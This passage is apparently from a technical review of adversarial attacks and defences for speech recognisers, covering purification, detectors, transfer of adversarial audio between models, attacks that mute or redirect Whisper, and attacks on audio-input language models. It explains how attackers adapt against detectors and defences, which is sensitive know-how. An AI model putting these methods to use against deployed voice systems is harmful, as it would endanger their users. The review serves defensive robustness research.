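*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a later defence, WavePurifier, that extends diffusion cleaning from single words to longer speech. The Whisper-small results in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also cover full transcripts, but the attacker had not prepared for AudioPure, so they can't show whether AudioPure's 84% on spoken digits has an equivalent for sentences.

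It is also difficult to choose how much noise to add, because a defender doesn't know in advance how large the perturbation will be. Against ten steps of PGD with a change of 0.002 per sample, AudioPure did best with one step of noise, which left 94% accuracy. Against a change of 0.016, one step of noise left 0% and five steps left 69%. Ten steps of noise lowered accuracy to 67% even against the smaller attack, because so much noise also removed parts of the word.

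Newer methods therefore adjust the cleaning to each recording. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes sample-specific noise injection, which uses a diffusion model to estimate how much noise each input needs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification* proposes setting the cleaning strength based on the response of a deepfake detector, a classifier that tells synthetic speech from real speech. Both rules give a white-box attacker something new to manipulate, because a perturbation that causes too little cleaning may survive it. An adaptive test would have to include the rule in the attacker's loss.

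The right amount of cleaning also depends on the task. A speech recogniser only has to recover the words, while a deepfake detector relies on faint traces of synthesis that cleaning may erase. A purifier that works for speech recognition may therefore harm deepfake detection, even though both tasks take a waveform as input.

### Checking an answer by recreating the input

WaveGuard checks whether a transcript is stable. In *Trust but Verify*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) instead check whether the input resembles its predicted label, by turning that label back into an input and comparing it with the original. If a recogniser returns "hey google", the recording should resemble someone saying "hey google".

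Yi and colleagues derive this method from a theory of why adversarial examples exist. A classifier reduces N input values to a much smaller set of M values before it decides. They prove that, for very small perturbations, the worst one changes these M values at least √(N/M) times as much as a random one of the same length does on average. For an MNIST classifier with 784 pixels and ten scores, the factor is about 9. For DeepSpeech, with 64,000 samples and about 5,600 output probabilities, it is about 3.4. The lower factor does not show that speech is harder to attack, because it is a minimum and the attacker's real advantage could be far larger on either system.

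*Trust but Verify* is unusual because it tests one idea on both DeepSpeech and MNIST. For speech, Yi and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read ten phrases from the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, then played the audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack with the target "he travels the fastest who travels alone". The detector fed DeepSpeech's transcript into the same synthesiser, measured the correlation between part of the new audio and the recording, and flagged any input that scored below 0.4.

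All ten adversarial recordings fell below the threshold, but so did some ordinary ones. DeepSpeech had misheard four of the ten phrases, for example returning "this care" for "despair", and the synthesiser read out the wrong words. The paper also lists near-zero correlations between every ordinary recording and its "reconstruction", but doesn't specify which transcript was used. If it was the correct transcript, the detector would have flagged every recording.

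The test leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because the speaker and the detector had the same synthetic voice. Two people saying the same sentence produce very different waveforms, and so does one person saying it twice. The detector could be quite strong in this setting. An attacker starting from unrelated speech would have to mix in the synthesiser's version of the target at about 7 dB below the original to reach a correlation of 0.4, at least in the part that the detector compares, and anyone could hear that. With human speakers, the detector would need a looser comparison, and that would also give the attacker more freedom.

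On MNIST, Yi and colleagues trained a separate generator for each digit and searched for the generated image closest to the input. For example, if the classifier returned 9 but the generator for 9 could not reproduce the image, the detector flagged it. This caught between 97% and 100% of adversarial images, depending on the digit, with at most 4.4% false alarms. A version that needed less computation hid a square in the middle of the image and predicted it from the remaining pixels. For the four digits reported in detail, it caught between 76% and 96%, with false alarms between 2% and 17%.

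The similar results on digits and speech don't show that the detector carries over. The digit experiments used single-step FGSM, while the speech experiments used a much stronger iterative attack. The two detectors shared an idea but no components, and the main experiments didn't test either one against an attacker who knew about it. The form of the output also matters, because it determines how much the defender has to be able to generate. Building a generator for each digit is far easier than recreating any sentence in any voice.

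### A detector trained on known attacks

In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) took the more direct approach of training a convolutional network to tell adversarial recordings from ordinary ones by their MFCCs, without using the recogniser.

They built two collections. The first had 900 adversarial recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, and the second had 1,800 one-word commands altered by a genetic algorithm that used no gradients. Each also had as many ordinary recordings as adversarial ones. They used three quarters of each collection for training and the rest for testing.

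| Trained on | Tested on DeepSpeech attacks | Tested on one-word attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech attacks | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| One-word attacks | 48.8% | 98.4% |
| Both | 95.5% | 96.4% |

A detector trained on one-word attacks did no better than chance at recognising attacks on DeepSpeech. It seems to have learned the traces of a particular attack rather than a property that all adversarial recordings share. However, accuracy stayed above 99% when Samizade and colleagues tested the detector on target phrases of a length it had not seen in training.

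The fall from 98.4% to 48.8% reflects a change in the recordings as well as in the attack. The first recordings were one-second commands, while the second were sentences of up to seven seconds, collected for a different purpose. Running both attacks on the same recordings would show how much of the drop comes from the attack.

Samizade and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could easily adapt, because the detector is a neural network. They could add the goal of fooling the detector to the CTC loss and use the detector's gradient to make a recording look ordinary. Carlini and Wagner had already beaten an image detector of this kind on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

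## From DeepSpeech to other speech recognisers

Most of the determined attacks on speech defences targeted DeepSpeech or DeepSpeech 2, which both combine recurrent layers with CTC. Many newer recognisers use neither. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, is a Transformer that generates its transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When a defence fails on DeepSpeech, the cause could be something all sequence models share or something specific to this design.

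Testing whether adversarial recordings made for one recogniser also fool another can show how much the recognisers have in common. This was the third question on the Cambridge poster. Adversarial images often transfer between models in this way. Evaluators use transfer to look for gradient masking, and it was the warning sign in the original results for thermometer encoding. But the check works only where adversarial examples transfer.

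### Nine copies of DeepSpeech

*SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, includes a large test of whether targeted attacks transfer between models. The researchers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in random seed. They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make one copy return one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, some quiet and some loud. None of them made another copy return the target phrase, even among its ten most likely transcripts.

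Training with the same random seed did not help. The survey attributes this to graphics cards, which introduce small random differences during training. The researchers also tried PGD with the perturbation's peak limited to 5%, and none of the 239,968 resulting recordings transferred either.

These totals overstate the evidence, because many of the recordings are snapshots of the same attack at different steps. With 98 recordings and 11 phrases, there are only 1,078 pairs. Even so, no successes in that many pairs is a clear result for this recogniser.

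Transfer did happen when the target was very close to the original. If a recogniser's first choice is "Mary had a little lamb", its second might be "Mary belittled a lamb". When the attacker aimed for the second choice, 6.5% of the quiet recordings and 40% of the loud ones transferred. For the third choice, the rates were 3% and 31%. According to the survey, the loud recordings transferred more often because a louder perturbation takes the recording further past the point where the first copy changes its answer, so it can still work on a copy that changes its answer at a slightly different point.

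### Why every word has to transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to find the cause by removing or replacing parts of DeepSpeech. The transfer rate stayed at 0% after every change, so they switched to a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 parameters, for the spoken digits one to nine. It used MFCCs and a simple recurrent layer to produce a character for each frame.

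They trained five copies and attacked each one, penalising larger perturbations but setting no fixed limit on their size. On average, 42% of the adversarial recordings also produced the target on another copy. They then changed one feature of the system at a time and retrained it.

| Change to the small recogniser | Share that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits as input | 19% |
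| Trainable layers in place of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| 30 possible words in place of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in a row in place of one | 4% |

This experiment separates the effects of input and output format unusually well. Once the system returned a single label, adversarial speech transferred about as reliably as adversarial images did in the same researchers' image test, where the rate was 100%, so using a waveform as input doesn't prevent transfer.

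The 19% for handwritten digits is harder to interpret. Abdullah and colleagues laid each image out as a line of 16,384 pixels and computed MFCCs from it, as if it were sound. Neighbouring pixels end up far apart in such a line, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers.

If each digit transfers independently with probability 0.42, four digits transfer with probability 0.42⁴, or about 3%, which is close to the observed 4%. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. The zero on DeepSpeech may therefore come largely from requiring every word to match, rather than from any special robustness in the recogniser. The recurrent layer also seems to matter, since replacing it doubled the transfer rate.

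### Louder perturbations

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) dispute the survey's conclusion. They started from the same attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 but made the perturbations more robust by adding random noise during the optimisation. They hid ten phrases in two-second clips of songs and saved up to 150 adversarial versions for each. Five of the phrases transferred to at least one other recogniser.

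| Target phrase | Worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also on a commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

They counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts, or in the service's top five. This rule is generous, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because the survey's phrases did not reach even the top ten.

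The loudness of Chen and colleagues' perturbations probably explains more. Their SNR was between about 4 and 12 dB, so their Euclidean length was between a quarter and two thirds of the song's. The targeted attack on an undefended DeepSpeech 2 succeeded with a much quieter perturbation, at 27 dB. Perturbations as loud as Chen and colleagues' may contain something close to real speech. That would also explain why, in the last two rows, recordings that failed on the next version of DeepSpeech still worked on an unrelated service.

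Chen and colleagues think adversarial recordings fail to transfer because they carry only weak features of the target phrase. CTC lets an attacker fit "weather" into about 120 milliseconds, too short a time for anyone to pronounce it, so another recogniser is unlikely to detect the word there.

The two results are compatible. Targeted transfer from DeepSpeech is possible, but so far only with perturbations that are plainly audible.

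Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, report similar results for "turn off the light" on three commercial services. Without added noise, one or two of 20 recordings worked on each service. With the best of several changes to the attack, up to 14 did. They sent a version of each recording to the services every ten steps, up to 200 times, and counted the recording as a success if any version worked. If each of 200 versions had an independent 1% chance of working, 87% of recordings would succeed at least once. Their success rates are therefore for an attacker who gets many tries, which makes the task easier than transfer alone.

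### One perturbation for every recording

Untargeted attacks should transfer more easily than targeted ones, because any transcription error by the second recogniser counts as a success. Universal perturbations are a strict test of this, because the attacker computes them in advance from other recordings. On images, a universal perturbation computed for the VGG-16 network also fooled GoogLeNet.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) built universal perturbations for DeepSpeech. Their algorithm goes through 5,000 training recordings one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to garble a recording's transcript, the algorithm finds a small change that makes it succeed, adds that change to the perturbation and cuts off anything above the size limit. They then tested the perturbations on a recogniser that uses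 WaveNet, a convolutional design. They counted an attack as successful if the character error rate, measured against the recogniser's transcript of the clean recording, was above 0.5.

| Largest change to a 16-bit sample | Mean relative loudness | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

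At −32 dB, about as quiet as Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, the perturbation made for DeepSpeech garbled 42% of the recordings on the WaveNet recogniser. The two recognisers therefore seem to share some weaknesses. How many is uncertain, because Neekhara and colleagues compared their perturbation with random noise only on DeepSpeech. If noise of any kind causes many errors on the WaveNet recogniser, part of the 42% is due to that sensitivity and not to weaknesses it shares with DeepSpeech.

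### Fine-tuned copies of public models

The 2020 survey describes one likely exception to its rule, a model fine-tuned from the one attacked. CommanderSong's adversarial songs had transferred from Kaldi to a commercial recogniser but not to DeepSpeech, and the survey suggests that the company may have fine-tuned a public Kaldi model. Fine-tuning changes a network's decisions only slightly, so an attack on the original could still work.

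Two papers on self-supervised recognisers, which learn from unlabelled audio before training on transcripts, also found that DeepSpeech is a poor guide to other recognisers. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that targeted attacks do transfer between such models. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) concludes that modern recognisers are "uniquely vulnerable".

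In October 2026, *TransferBreaker* confirmed the survey's guess for untargeted attacks. The researchers fine-tuned four public recognisers, wav2vec2, MMS and two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker had the public model but never saw or queried the fine-tuned one. At an SNR of at least 27 dB, the attacks raised the average WER of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%.

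The form of the output seems to have made little difference here. Under attack, the WER in Polish was 86.2% for wav2vec2, which uses CTC, and 86.7% for the medium-sized Whisper, which does not.

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the average WER under attack to 42.8%. TransferBreaker's defence reduced it to 27.8%, and its WER on ordinary speech was 18.9%. During fine-tuning, this defence uses some perturbations computed on the public model and others computed from the combined gradients of the public and fine-tuned models. It also penalises the fine-tuned model if its internal representation of an adversarial recording differs from the public model's representation of the clean one.

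An attacker who knows this procedure can apply it to the same public model with other data and attack the resulting copy. On Polish and Portuguese, this attack raised the WER of the defended models to between 37% and 49%, depending on the recogniser. Without the perturbations that combine both gradients and the penalty, the WER was between 49% and 63%.

These results weaken the 2020 survey's argument that white-box attacks are a minor threat to real systems because attackers rarely have the weights and attacks rarely transfer. If an organisation fine-tunes a public model, attackers already have most of what they need to spoil its transcripts. *TransferBreaker* tested only untargeted attacks, so it does not show whether attackers could also choose what the transcript says.

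### What a failed transfer attack proves

If an attack made for one model beats a defence on another, the defence has failed, regardless of its gradients. A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence that the defence works, especially on speech.

Suppose a researcher retrains DeepSpeech with thermometer-coded features and then tests it with adversarial recordings made for the original model. The targeted attacks would almost certainly fail even if the encoding did nothing, because retraining alone stopped every targeted attack in the 2020 survey. The same test on a digit classifier could reveal a real weakness. Someone who ran both tests might conclude that the encoding protects speech better than images, even though the transfer test doesn't work on speech.

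A control would prevent this mistake. The researcher trains a second recogniser without the defence and counts how many attacks transfer to it. If none do, the test can't measure whether the defence reduces transfer. Untargeted attacks and near-miss targets are more useful because more of them succeed on the undefended control. If 60% of attacks succeeded on the control and 20% on the defended recogniser, the defence would at least have reduced transfer, though a white-box attacker might still beat it.

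WaveGuard's test with scaled-up perturbations avoids the retraining problem because the recogniser's weights stayed the same. But *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) notes that papers on attacks against speech recognisers rarely even claim that the attacks transfer. Evaluators of speech defences therefore often lack a quick check for gradient masking and have to rely on approximated gradients or attacks that don't use gradients.

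### Writing one token at a time

Recognisers also differ in how they turn audio into text. CTC treats the symbols in different frames as independent given the audio. An attention decoder makes each token depend on the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = ∏ₘ P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In Whisper, an encoder processes the recording x, and a decoder receives the encoder's output together with the text so far. The decoder assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of more than 50,000, picks one, and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the transcript.

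To produce a target t, the attacker minimises

−Σₘ log P(tₘ | x + δ, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

This loss is simpler than the CTC loss because there are no alignments to add up. But each term is computed as if the decoder had already written the earlier target tokens. This makes later tokens easier to produce, but doesn't help with the first, which has no target tokens before it. After "browse to evil dot", for example, the decoder may give "com" a high probability almost regardless of the audio.

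Suppose a target has ten tokens. The first has probability 0.3, and each of the others has probability 0.99 given the target tokens before it. The average loss per token is only 0.13, so the attack looks nearly finished. But if the speaker's first word has probability 0.6, greedy decoding picks that word, and the other nine probabilities no longer apply because they were conditioned on the target's first token. The transcript may then look nothing like the target. With CTC and greedy decoding, a wrong letter in one frame doesn't change the letters in other frames, so an attack that almost works usually gives a transcript close to the target.

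In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found it hard to fool Whisper with Carlini and Wagner's method, and particularly hard to change the first token. They doubled that token's weight in the loss, which worked well. If they had used only the unmodified attack, Whisper would have looked more robust than it was.

The two mechanisms also fail differently. CTC can output at most one character per frame, so the length of the recording limits the length of the transcript. An attention decoder's output is not tied to the frames in this way, so it can stop before the speech has begun or continue with fluent text that nobody spoke. However, wav2vec2, which uses CTC, also reached a WER of 117% on Portuguese under attack, so a WER above 100% does not prove that a model invented text.

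### Attacks on Whisper and speech-language models

Whisper was trained on a very large and varied collection of recordings, which made it resistant to ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj tested whether this also protected it from adversarial noise. For the largest model, white noise as strong as the speech (an SNR of 0 dB) gave a WER of 32.6% on LibriSpeech. Untargeted PGD at 40 dB, with a perturbation a hundredth of the white noise's amplitude, gave 34.1%. Smaller versions did worse, with WERs of up to 96.1%.

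They also tried to make Whisper transcribe recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". This worked on 76% to 100% of recordings for the English-only models and 53% to 82% for the multilingual ones. These rates are rough because the test used only 17 recordings, each worth about six percentage points. They also say they counted only attacks with an SNR above 30 dB, yet they list averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the two largest multilingual models.

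Multilingual Whisper has another weakness, which resembles that of a digit classifier. Before transcribing, it predicts a single label for the language being spoken. Olivier and Raj attacked only this label, with 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB. The WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, and by 16 to 60 percentage points for English and Italian, on which Whisper performed much better. A single universal perturbation at about 40 dB raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language they tested.

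In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) also attacked a single decision, whether to stop transcribing. They computed a 0.64-second noise for each of eight Whisper models and played it before the unchanged speech. The noise made the decoder choose the end token first, so the transcript was empty. This worked on 97.8% to 99.7% of LibriSpeech recordings, depending on the model, while random noise of the same length had no effect. The failures were mostly long recordings, and even their transcripts were much shorter.

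DeepSpeech was also easy to silence, but Carlini and Wagner had to make every frame return a blank or a space, whereas one token was enough to silence Whisper. Hussain and colleagues' argument from time steps doesn't hold for a recogniser in which one early choice determines everything that follows.

More recent work has moved to larger recognisers and to language models that accept audio. The language models may answer a recording instead of transcribing it, and the WER is then meaningless because there is no correct transcript to compare the output with. Researchers can still test whether an attack produces one exact output, as *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* did in 2025. For an untargeted attack, they first have to decide which answers count as wrong, a difficulty that Rando and colleagues also describe for text chatbots.

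### Defences beyond DeepSpeech

Olivier and Raj briefly tested randomised smoothing on the second-smallest multilingual Whisper model. With noise of σ = 0.02, the WER under PGD at 35 dB fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but on ordinary speech it rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. More noise made both figures worse. They do not mention averaging gradients over the noise, a step that strengthened the attack on DeepSpeech 2, so 35.6% may be too low. Still, smoothing has partially protected DeepSpeech 2, an earlier Transformer and Whisper.

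Few other defences have such broad support. The table separates tests where the attacker worked against the defended system from tests where the attacker ignored the defence or lacked the defended model's weights.

| Defence | White-box attack on the defended system | Weaker tests on other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | DeepSpeech 2, a Transformer, Whisper | |
| Adversarial training | Spoken-digit classifier | Whisper, wav2vec2, MMS |
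| Simple input cleaning | DeepSpeech, spoken-digit classifier | Kaldi, Whisper |
| AudioPure | Spoken-digit classifier | Whisper |
| Temporal-dependency detector | DeepSpeech | Kaldi, Wav2letter+, Google's speech service |
| WaveGuard | DeepSpeech | Lingvo |
| Dropout detector | DeepSpeech | |
| Noise in the mel spectrogram | DeepSpeech 2 | |

Simple cleaning failed whether the model output a transcript or a single label, so its failure is fairly well established. The more encouraging results, for WaveGuard's mel inversion and LPC, the dropout detector, and adding noise to the mel spectrogram, all come from DeepSpeech or its successor.

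The detectors may behave differently on Whisper. Whisper uses an attention decoder, so one changed word near the start of a transcript can alter everything after it. The dropout detector's transcripts of an ordinary recording might therefore vary more and cause more false alarms.

The muting attack is a problem for detectors that compare two transcripts. In the temporal-dependency test, noise placed before the speech is in both the whole recording and its first part, so both transcripts would probably be empty and therefore match. WaveGuard would also miss the attack if the noise still muted the speech after the transformation. A defender could catch this particular attack by flagging any recording that contains audible speech but produces no text.
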